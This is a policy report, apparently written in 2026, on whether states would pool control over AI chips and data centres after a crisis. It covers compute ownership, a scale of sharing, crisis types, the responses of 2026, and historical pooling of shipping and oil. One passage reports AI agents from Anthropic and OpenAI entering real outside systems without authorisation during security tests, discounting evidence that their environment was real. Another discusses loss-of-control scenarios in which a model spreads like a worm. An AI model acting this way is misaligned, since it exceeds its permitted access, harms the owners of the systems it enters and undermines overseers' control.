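# International sharing of control over national AI compute after a major crisis

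## What would states be sharing if they shared control over AI compute?

Compute means the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the data centres that house and power them. Private companies own most of it, and each state regulates the compute on its territory. Rival powers have so far not put their compute under joint control. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states give one another, or a joint body, some control over its use, though the proposals differ a good deal in what states would hand over. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that durable international governance of AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is plainly worse than coordinating.

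### What the chips do

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Running the model, called inference, uses the finished weights to compute an answer to a request. Both require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and AI chips do many of these at once. AI chips are commonly compared with the H100, which the American designer Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a running microwave oven.

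Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. One H100 chip running continuously at its rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second would need about 16,000 years to do that, so developers link tens of thousands of chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

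Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while a single copy runs on only a few. Serving the public still takes a great many chips, because so many people use the models at once. OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and training, taken together, and inference (running finished models), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Joint control over large data centres would thus cover training new models and selling existing ones on a mass scale, but it would hardly affect someone privately running a single copy.

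### Why governments look to the chips first

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other inputs to AI systems: data, algorithms and skilled people. It rates compute high on four properties, and none of the other inputs high on any of them. Outsiders can detect compute, because a large data centre needs conspicuous amounts of power and cooling. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it, whereas data and algorithms spread at almost no cost once published. Inspectors can count chips and work out what they can do from their known specifications. Finally, very few firms can make the chips.

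Compute is also what economists call a rival good, because a chip running one computation cannot run another at the same time. A state that lends chips loses machine time but can take the chips back later. Model weights can be copied, so a state that shares them can still use them but can never be sure of getting every copy back.

Outsiders already estimate the size of data centres without the owner's help. Epoch AI's analysts start from announcements and news reports, then study satellite images, building permits and sometimes thermal imagery, and infer the power supply from the visible cooling equipment (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). Epoch AI reports that about 80 per cent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Using this method, it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 170 megawatts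 and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s (*Huawei Horinger*).

The counting has gaps, and some matter a great deal between rivals. Barnett points to smuggled chips, which leave no formal records, and to military sites that a government may refuse to open. Sastry and colleagues add that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. A slower problem is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, on the estimates Barnett collects. Even at the low end, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train this year would take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. An agreement that covers only the largest sites would therefore become less effective unless its members kept lowering the size threshold.

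### Who holds it

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the most quoted shares of global AI compute: about 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the European Union. The American and Chinese figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but that paper reports them as shares of its own dataset, which is a sample. The blueprint's chart shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million.

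A newer count, based on customs records and domestic production figures, shows that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives no figure for the EU. Both methods give the United States roughly three quarters of the total, five to seven times China's share. China's share is less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

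Ownership is more concentrated than location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. Owners often rent their chips to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used by the five largest American developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the world total. A joint body with authority only over frontier developers would therefore have no control over most of the world's AI chips.

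Production is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and on high-bandwidth memory from two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, and one American firm, Micron. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain in China, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea host comparatively little compute, yet each could slow its growth everywhere. This puts them in a strong position because chip production now limits how fast compute can be built, as CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's figures. If that pace continues, about 70 per cent of the compute in existence a year from now has yet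 to be built, so an agreement that covered only today's stock would soon cover a minority of the total.

Several governments can have some control over the same machine. Noetra, a Japanese venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction because the chips are American. Similarly, three American firms hold 65 per cent of the EU market for cloud services, according to the European Parliament (2025). Few governments own much AI compute, so a state could mainly share its legal authority to license, inspect, restrict or shut down machines that others own.

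### A scale of sharing

States can share that authority to very different degrees. The table lists arrangements for one imaginary data centre in state A, from the mildest to the most far-reaching.

| Step | Example | Who decides what the chips run |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | A lists the site's chips and their owner in an international registry | A and the operator |
| Accepting inspection | Foreign inspectors visit and check the chips against the registry | A and the operator |
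| Accepting limits | A forbids any training run there above an agreed number of operations | A and the operator, below the ceiling |
| Giving others a veto or off-switch | A very large run starts only if state B also releases a digital key | A and B together |
| Letting a joint body allocate computing time | A council of member states assigns a third of the site's hours to projects it selects | The council, for those hours |
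| Handing over ownership | A transfers the site to an international organisation with its own staff and budget | The organisation |

States begin to pool control over compute when one state can veto another's decisions about it, because those decisions then need the consent of both. A state that only tells others what it does with its compute, or promises to stay under a ceiling, still decides alone within the limits of its promise.

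Some strict proposals fall below this line. Under the regime Barnett outlines, states would ban training above a compute threshold, gather all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onward and open all of this to international verification. Each government would still impose the rules at home. The regime combines information, inspection and limits, and it could constrain a country's AI industry far more than a veto that nobody used. This is possible because the scale ranks arrangements by who makes the decision, not by how much a state gives up in practice.

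There are also proposals for the upper steps. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, in which no single actor could start a risky training run, and a joint AI "megaproject". Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to coordinate machines such as Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips, so they could train a model none could afford alone.

One-sided power over another country's chips is not shared control. The United States can restrict what Nvidia sells to Japan, while Japan has no comparable power over the chips in Tennessee or Texas. Japan depends on the United States in this respect, but the two countries have not pooled control, because the American decision takes effect without any joint procedure.

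States that pool control can do so in one of two ways. Under intergovernmental control, representatives of the states decide together and each state carries out the decision itself. Under supranational control, a body independent of the member states makes decisions that bind them even when they disagree.

### Chips, models and benefits

Control over chips is separate from control over models, and both are separate from access to what the models produce. For example, several Chinese developers publish the weights of near-frontier models, which anyone can obtain at very low cost, as Brookings notes. Foreign users then have the model and, if they have their own hardware, most of its benefits, but they gain no say over the chips in China that trained it.

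Conversely, a government could give foreign states a veto over large training runs on its soil while the company that owns the resulting weights kept them secret and kept the revenue. Rivals may find this easier to agree on. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that requires third-party access to confidential weights and training processes. Counting chips, or vetoing runs based only on their size, requires less access. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, by Barnett's figure, and fit on a portable drive, so a state that let inspectors near weights would risk having them copied, which it would not risk by letting inspectors count chips.

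A state can also lose access to the benefits of AI while chips and weights stay where they are. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Brookings cites the episode as a reason for other countries to build their own capacity. A state that accepts joint control of its chips in return for the use of someone else's models would also need a guarantee of access to those models, since joint control of hardware does not provide one.

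### What would count as a major crisis

A major crisis here means an abrupt event involving AI systems or the compute behind them that does grave harm in more than one country, or that leads several governments at once to believe such harm is near. An event that meets this definition counts whether or not governments respond by sharing anything. Four types of crisis are worth separating because they would make different steps on the scale attractive.

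One possible crisis is misuse that causes mass harm. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone design a new pathogen. A shared off-switch might have stopped the attackers if they rented computing time from a large cloud company, but not if they had a copy of the model's weights and a few chips. In the second case, governments would have more reason to prevent the training of the next such model than to police every machine that can run the current one.

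A second type is loss of control, in which operators cannot stop an AI system from pursuing goals they did not intend. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a future model might spread through networks like a computer worm. Speed would matter more than fair representation in such a crisis, and the case for an off-switch that works across borders is strongest here because a system that one country shuts down could keep running in another.

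Infrastructure or markets may also fail. AI systems that many banks or power companies rely on could break down together, or the supply of compute itself could collapse. Epoch AI has modelled a shock to chip production in Taiwan and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. In a shortage, governments would want someone to decide which hospitals, grids and armed forces get the remaining computing time, so the relevant form of shared control would be joint allocation rather than a veto.

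The last type is a sudden lead by one state, which may cause no visible damage. Suppose one country's developers train a model that can do most AI research by itself. Barnett notes that such a model could drive rapid progress through inference alone, so rivals could no longer tell how far behind they were by counting the chips used for training. They would have urgent reasons to ask for a say over the leader's data centres, but the leader would have more to lose by agreeing than in any of the other cases.

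## Would a crisis make governments share control, or hold on to it more tightly?

After some disasters, governments accepted common rules that they had resisted for years; in others, they kept scarce goods at home and blamed one another. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, makes the fullest case for cooperation. It argues that well-prepared states could agree on binding rules quickly after a disaster.

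### How a shock could break the deadlock

The argument starts from the obstacles to cooperation. The United States hosts many of the leading AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to bind them by treaty, while China will not give outsiders access to weights and training processes. International institutions cannot enforce rules against either. The UN usually decides by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the most reluctant member will accept. Regulators also have far less money than the companies they regulate. Chatham House contrasts an industry estimate of $527 billion for the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act. Finally, governments disagree about basic facts, partly because the companies hold most of the evidence on what their models can do.

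A focusing event, a rare and highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds public attention, might remove these obstacles. Better summits would not, because none of the obstacles comes from a failure to see the risks. A focusing event makes inaction more politically damaging. It also leaves less time for decisions and makes them harder to block, which temporarily shifts power to a small group of officials, regulators or technical experts. Chatham House points to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, after which states adopted nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had held up.

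In this account, whether a crisis leads to lasting change depends on four things. People have to see the event as a common crisis and not as one company's accident. Decision-makers need authority that others accept, and a route for turning decisions into action, such as a legal mandate, an international forum or an emergency procedure. Enough of the important players must still want the reform once the shock has worn off. Chatham House adds that crises speed up the use of existing routes and rarely create new ones, which matters a great deal for compute.

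The opening that a crisis creates closes as public attention moves on, interest groups regroup, and ordinary politics returns or another crisis takes over. A treaty that takes years to negotiate would come too late, so the paper's advice is mostly about what to prepare in advance. Past crises have often produced governance of some kind, though Wilkinson and colleagues concede that it has not reliably been good. States that came unprepared ended up with rules written by others.

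A crisis would affect some obstacles more than others. It could change how Washington and Beijing weigh the risks of doing nothing, and it would bring AI to the attention of ministers who now treat it as a side issue. But regulators would still lack staff and chips. A crisis might well deepen the disagreement over facts, because a government whose company caused the damage would have reasons to hide what went wrong. The argument that a crisis would lead governments to share control therefore holds only if the main powers understand the crisis in the same way, and in many crises they do not.

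### Three past crises

The Chatham House researchers used desk research and expert interviews to compare three crises and find out what separates productive crises from wasted ones. They chose cases that differed in global impact, in how far one country's outcome depended on another's, and in style of response.

The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is their example of success. The crisis began in the American subprime mortgage market and spread through credit links between banks worldwide. Chatham House puts the loss in asset value at more than $2 trillion. Central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, and governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. Stricter capital rules for banks followed under the Basel III framework. Regulators also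 began to score the largest banks, and those above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and a capital surcharge. Poorer countries had little influence on any of this, though the crisis hit them too.

Even this success ranks fairly low on the scale of sharing. Basel III sets common minimum levels of capital, which each state imposes on its own banks, so it counts as accepting limits. Neither the G20 nor the Financial Stability Board can overrule a member government. If governments responded to an AI crisis as well as they did to the financial crisis, they would probably agree on common ceilings for training runs rather than create a joint council to decide what the chips run.

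The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was a smaller crisis. It used ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them, and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Over a third of the trusts in England's National Health Service found encrypted files, and the attack cost the service £92 million. Private security firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre exchanged information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by the same evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

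COVID-19 suggests that governments may not share control even in a severe global crisis. They quarrelled over the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines, and each followed its own policy, from voluntary measures in Sweden to mandatory quarantine in China, although the scale and urgency of the pandemic gave them strong reason to cooperate. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and the later Pandemic Agreement has no binding commitments on the most contentious points, such as fair access to vaccines.

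From these cases Chatham House derives four conditions for a lasting result:

- harm that falls on all the major powers about equally, so that none can gain from it or shift the blame;
- institutions that already exist and can act;
- agreement on what happened and why;
- concentrated authority, which lets somebody whom others accept decide quickly.

In the researchers' view, the response to the financial crisis met all the conditions. The response to WannaCry succeeded only inside Britain, and the response to COVID-19 met neither the condition on institutions nor the one on facts.

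The study's three hand-picked cases can suggest these conditions but not test them, because four conditions that each either hold or fail can combine in sixteen ways. All four held in the financial crisis, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most or whether three would have been enough. The researchers also knew how each case had ended when they identified the conditions. Chernobyl, which they count as a success, fits the conditions poorly because the damage fell far more heavily on the Soviet Union than on the United States.

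Great powers also race one another for AI compute, but not for bank capital rules or ransomware, and this difference may matter more than the number of cases. Of the three cases, vaccines were the closest to a scarce strategic good, and national interest prevailed even though every government stood to gain from ending the pandemic sooner.

### Which AI crises would favour sharing

Chatham House thinks cooperation is most likely after a failure of infrastructure or markets that hits all the major powers alike. A simultaneous breakdown at the main AI providers could stop banks, hospitals and food distributors in many countries, and financial regulators already have trusted experts and long practice in working across borders. But the harm might not be equal. American and Chinese businesses largely rely on different providers, so a failure at an American company would hurt Europe and Japan much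 more than China. Equal harm is therefore more likely among allies than between rivals. A chip shortage would harm China much more than the United States, so the United States could put off cooperating.

Loss of control would give governments a strong common interest, since a system that escaped its operators could threaten every country and no government would benefit from letting it run. The other conditions look weak. No institution has the authority to order a shutdown in several countries at once. Most national AI safety institutes now only advise and monitor, and Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give them formal powers for a crisis. It would also be hard to establish what had happened. Outsiders could not easily tell an accident from a deliberate cyberattack, and the country where the system came from might withhold the logs, as countries have withheld evidence about the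 origin of other disasters.

If attackers used a model to make a pathogen, the crisis would resemble COVID-19. The disease would spread everywhere, but governments would argue about whose model had helped and who had released it. The quickest remedy is to cut off access to the most capable models, and each government can make its own companies do that without other governments' agreement.

A sudden lead by one state does not meet the first condition, because the leader suffers no harm. The leader would guard its data centres more closely, and its rivals would try to catch up or interfere. Chatham House describes the race as one for an advantage that the loser could not match, which gives the winner good reason not to share. Of the four types of crisis, this one most clearly favours keeping control national.

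Conditions for sharing control are best after a breakdown in banking or power supply, when governments mainly have to exchange information and divide up computing time. They are worse after a loss of control over AI, when an off-switch that works across borders would be most useful, because the only condition met is a common interest.

### The case for expecting closure

Chatham House's finding about existing routes also supports the opposite conclusion, that governments would hold on to control more tightly, because the routes that exist today are mostly national. Existing laws in many countries let a minister ban an export or requisition property within days, whereas no international body has comparable powers over AI. If a crisis concentrates authority, it will probably do so in national governments, whose officials answer to their own voters. Governments will probably be even more tempted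 to hoard chips than they were to hoard vaccines, because a state that keeps its chips keeps the means to train the next model.

Closure helps in a shortage, but it does nothing about a rogue system or a copied model already running abroad, where a government needs others to act. Governments might then try closure first and share control only after national measures had visibly failed. That sequence is plausible, but it takes time, and the political opportunity to share control may have passed by then.

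Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, object to any plan that counts on a disaster. If governments start only after one, they write, "we will already have failed". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, wrote in July as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. They suggest that the first AI crisis may be a cyberattack, a financial shock, a rupture in the labour market or a biological incident, and argue that building safeguards beforehand is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage.

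Chesterman and Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could found it without waiting for the United States and China, and they name Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the candidates.

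The two positions are closer than they sound, because Chatham House does not recommend inaction, and Chesterman and Hall do not expect the great powers to join soon. They disagree about how much can be built while the great powers stay out. An agency without the United States and China would reach at most a fifth of AI compute, and its tasks would keep it at the lowest step of the scale. But the Financial Stability Forum was also a modest body before the 2008 crisis strengthened it, and a future crisis could do the same for a weak agency that already had staff, procedures and some reputation.

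In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, gives a different reason to act quickly: within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware may make even the leading AI projects too small to monitor. Miotti campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) and has an interest in a short deadline. The argument still applies to shared control of compute, because a late crisis could make governments willing to share the large data centres after AI development had stopped depending on them.

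### What alarmed governments in 2026

The year 2026 offers a small first test. It began with a clear American refusal in February, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke at a summit in India of rejecting global governance in favour of national AI sovereignty (The White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

In April, Anthropic withheld its new model Mythos from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours. This was a warning about what the model could do, and no attacker had used it that way.

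Over the summer, AI agents entered systems they were not authorized to access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their environment was real. OpenAI disclosed similar break-ins. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. Reports about other laboratories followed.

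None of this was the kind of major crisis the argument is about. It did not cause grave harm across several countries, and the damage it did cause was uneven and hard for the public to see. The official responses show which measures governments use when AI worries them, but they cannot show what governments would do after a catastrophe.

### What governments did next

The table places the main official responses on the scale of sharing.

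| Date in 2026 | Response | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| June | US executive order on vetting models before release | None: developers inform their own government |
| 12 June | US order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | None: foreigners lose access |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and channel for AI incidents | Exchanging information, once the channel works |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None: companies check themselves |
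| 16 November | US curbs on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones | None: Washington decides alone |
| 19 November | US–China understanding on military AI | Accepting limits, on weapons and not on compute |

Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI in May because he worried that such a policy could dull America's technological edge, Newsday (2026) reports. The version he signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

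The directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was legally binding. The Commerce Department's ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it applied to allies and rivals alike. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern. American officials had previously applied export controls to chips and other hardware, and this was the first major use of such controls directly on AI models.

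This is the year's best evidence for the closure thesis. A government alarmed by a new capability used a national law to shut out the rest of the world. But closure can be hard to sustain. American customers also lost access to the models, and the department withdrew the controls after 18 days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and inform it of malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. OpenAI meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with officials. Washington therefore ended June with more influence over its developers than before, while foreign governments gained none.

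In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. Both sides published the agreement. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence". The agreement came seven months after Kratsios's speech and a few weeks after the summer's break-ins, and it is the development that best fits Chatham House's argument. It is less certain that the break-ins caused it, because the channel was one item in a wide package that also covered tariffs and coal.

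The channel is still mostly a plan. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the September announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify a call or what each side would tell the other. These gaps are serious because, if Chinese operators lost control of a system in a rented data centre in Singapore, neither government would know from the agreement whether to report it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested that later talks could cover procedures for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Procedures for uncontrollable agents could lead to more sharing of control, since they raise the question of who may switch off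 what. Trump's own aim was more modest: before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The domestic response came four days after the announcement with China, when Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of control, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text at length. The accord mentions the unintended hacking of technical systems among the risks, which reflects the summer's incidents.

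The accord binds nobody. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States notes that the signatories "believe" that companies "should" adopt the controls, which no regulator can enforce. They use the word "will" only when they promise to keep meeting about standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House but did not sign. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips, only Google and Meta are parties, and the text covers models but not the data centres that run them.

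Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, restating the February position more bluntly. The next day Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a person taking part (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and Voice of America (2026) found no mention of the understanding in the written statements from the talks. The limit is weak because nobody has written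 it down and nobody can check it, but it is the only limit on the use of AI that the two rivals reached during the year.

On compute itself, Washington and Beijing moved apart. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing time. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* traces the curbs to divisions inside the American administration. Because they were not a response to an AI accident, they are little evidence of how governments behave in a crisis, but they do affect the starting position for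 the next one. Washington now has more say over what data centres in other countries may run and for whom, and it gained this without offering the host states or China a comparable say over its own. The two leaders' next chance to discuss it is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

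## When have states pooled a vital resource in an emergency?

Governments have shared control over vital resources in earlier emergencies, though none shared control over compute in 2026. In 1918 Britain, France, Italy and the United States jointly planned the use of their merchant ships. Since 1974 a treaty has obliged a group of oil-importing countries to share their oil in a severe shortage. Rivals have shared less control. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules on warning and helping other countries, but each kept full control over its own reactors.

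### Merchant ships in the First World War

The Allies could buy food and munitions from most of the world as long as they had money and ships to carry the goods. Early in 1917 German submarines began sinking merchant ships without warning. Arthur Salter's *Allied Shipping Control* (1921) reports that Britain lost an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 and 80 a month in the first half of 1917. By the end of 1917 the merchant fleets of Britain, France and Italy had shrunk from 24.5 million tons before the war to 18 million, and direct war service took up about 5.5 million of that. Salter directed the requisitioning of British ships and chaired the executive of the joint body that followed, so he knew its work from the inside but also had an interest in its reputation.

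France and Italy had so far negotiated with Britain for the ships they lacked. An inter-Allied shipping committee had achieved little. Salter thought this was because it included neither ministers who could speak for their governments nor the officials who arranged ships and supplies. In the autumn of 1917 the French commerce minister came to London and asked for equal sacrifice, with each country cutting its imports to a similar standard and ships going where the remaining need was greatest. British officials were wary because this would send more British ships to France and Italy. But on 3 November the three governments agreed to treat the transport of food as a common burden.

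At a conference in Paris later that month, some delegates wanted a complete pool of ships under an international board with full executive power, but the conference rejected this. Britain and the United States in particular could hardly hand over the ships on which their armies and civilians depended to a board that might outvote them. The delegates also doubted that one office could manage so many ships, or that its members could force cuts on the ministries that ordered food and munitions. Instead, they created the Allied Maritime Transport Council, which first met in London on 11 March 1918.

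The Council consisted of two ministers each from Britain, France and Italy and delegates from the United States. It met only four times before the Armistice. Between meetings, an executive of four officials, one from each country, handled daily work, and about twenty committees of specialists covered individual goods from wheat to explosives. Each country declared what it needed to import and which ships it had. The committee for each product compared and trimmed the requests, and the executive checked the total against what the ships could carry. If the total was still too high, the committees had to cut again. Each government then gave the orders to its own ships.

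The first of these balance sheets showed that the countries wanted to import 10 million tons more than the available ships could carry. A month later the gap was still 8.5 million tons, because new military demands kept offsetting the savings. The officials needed a common measure for goods as different as sugar and steel. In September they told the committees that every 5,000 tons cut from a supply programme would let another 1,000 American soldiers reach France.

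Grain shipments show how the sharing worked. The Wheat Executive, an older joint body, bought grain for Britain, France and Italy and divided it among them. France and Italy sent what ships they could, and Britain diverted ships of its own to carry the rest, about a million tons of cereals from April to July. Britain had reserved the right to withhold ships from an ally that used its own ships badly, but never exercised that right.

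Joint planning also saved voyages that no country could have saved alone. Italy was using fast passenger liners to carry food, while Britain and the United States were moving soldiers in ships less suited to passengers. The executive arranged for the liners to carry soldiers and for Britain to give Italy cargo space in return. It also arranged for mines in southern France to send coal to Italy, partly by rail, and for Britain to replace that coal by the short route across the Channel. Italy received about 440,000 tons of coal a month in 1917. In the first full month of the new arrangement, 625,000 tons were on their way.

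The Council directly commanded only about 500,000 tons of shipping, which the Allies had chartered from neutral countries. For all other ships it depended on governments' consent. Salter argues that more formal power would have added nothing. A board that decided unanimously would have been no stronger than an advisory one, and a board that decided by majority would have broken up as soon as a government thought a decision unjust. The Council had influence because its members could carry out the plans they agreed to. When the British Shipping Controller agreed to a plan, for example, he could return to his ministry and order the ships to sail.

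Pooling worked less well for Britain and the United States in the Second World War. In January 1942 they declared their shipping pooled and set up a Combined Shipping Adjustment Board. But the American Army and Navy controlled most of the ships and refused to share responsibility with the board, and by the spring of 1943 it had little to do.

The Council of 1918's contribution to the Allied victory is harder to judge, because convoys also cut shipping losses and American shipyards were expanding. The United States did not join fully until shortly before the war ended, and Salter himself writes that the real test would have come in the spring of 1919.

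The Council lost its authority almost as soon as the fighting stopped. Its executive had foreseen this and proposed turning the Council into a general economic council for the transition to peace. Britain put the idea to the other governments two days after the Armistice, but the United States wanted to close the wartime bodies and build new ones where necessary. The executive had also asked for Armistice terms that would put German merchant ships to work under the Council. The Allies left this out, and nearly a million tons of shipping lay idle for about four months while Europe was short of food. In April 1919 the Supreme Economic Council, a body much like the one the executive had proposed in November, absorbed the Council.

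The Allies had pooled their ships to win the war, but they did not do so again for a later shortage that only made everyone poorer. Salter's explanation is that money had replaced shipping as the main limit on imports, and that the richer countries no longer had the same reason to lend. But ships were still scarce in March 1919, when port congestion, repairs and the threat of strikes made the shortage comparable to the worst of the war.

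### Sharing oil by treaty

Arab oil exporters cut off supplies to the United States and the Netherlands in 1973. The next year, sixteen governments signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, which created the International Energy Agency (IEA). France and Norway had attended the preparatory conference in Washington but, according to the agreement's 1975 reprint, did not sign. France joined the IEA later.

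The governments agreed that their emergency duties would take effect in any future crisis that deprived the group of a set share of its normal oil consumption. If the group loses at least 7 per cent, every member must cut its consumption by 7 per cent and the members must share the available oil. If the group loses 12 per cent or more, every member must cut its consumption by 10 per cent. If only one member suffers a shortage, it bears the first 7 per cent itself, and the others supply the rest in proportion to their own consumption.

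Even in normal times, each member must hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of its net oil imports and have a plan ready to reduce demand. The reserves stay under national control, and the agency owns no oil.

A simplified example shows who would owe oil to whom. Suppose the group has only two members, and each consumes 100 units of oil a day. Country A produces 60 and imports 40, while country B produces 40 and imports 60. Exporters then cut their sales to B by 20 units a day. The group has lost 20 of its 200 units, or 10 per cent, so the lower trigger applies.

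| Units of oil a day | A | B | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Supply after the embargo | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Permitted consumption after a 7 per cent cut | 93 | 93 | 186 |
| Oil to be drawn from own reserves | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Right to current supply | 90.6 | 89.4 | 180 |
| Oil owed to or due from the other country | owes 9.4 | receives 9.4 | 0 |

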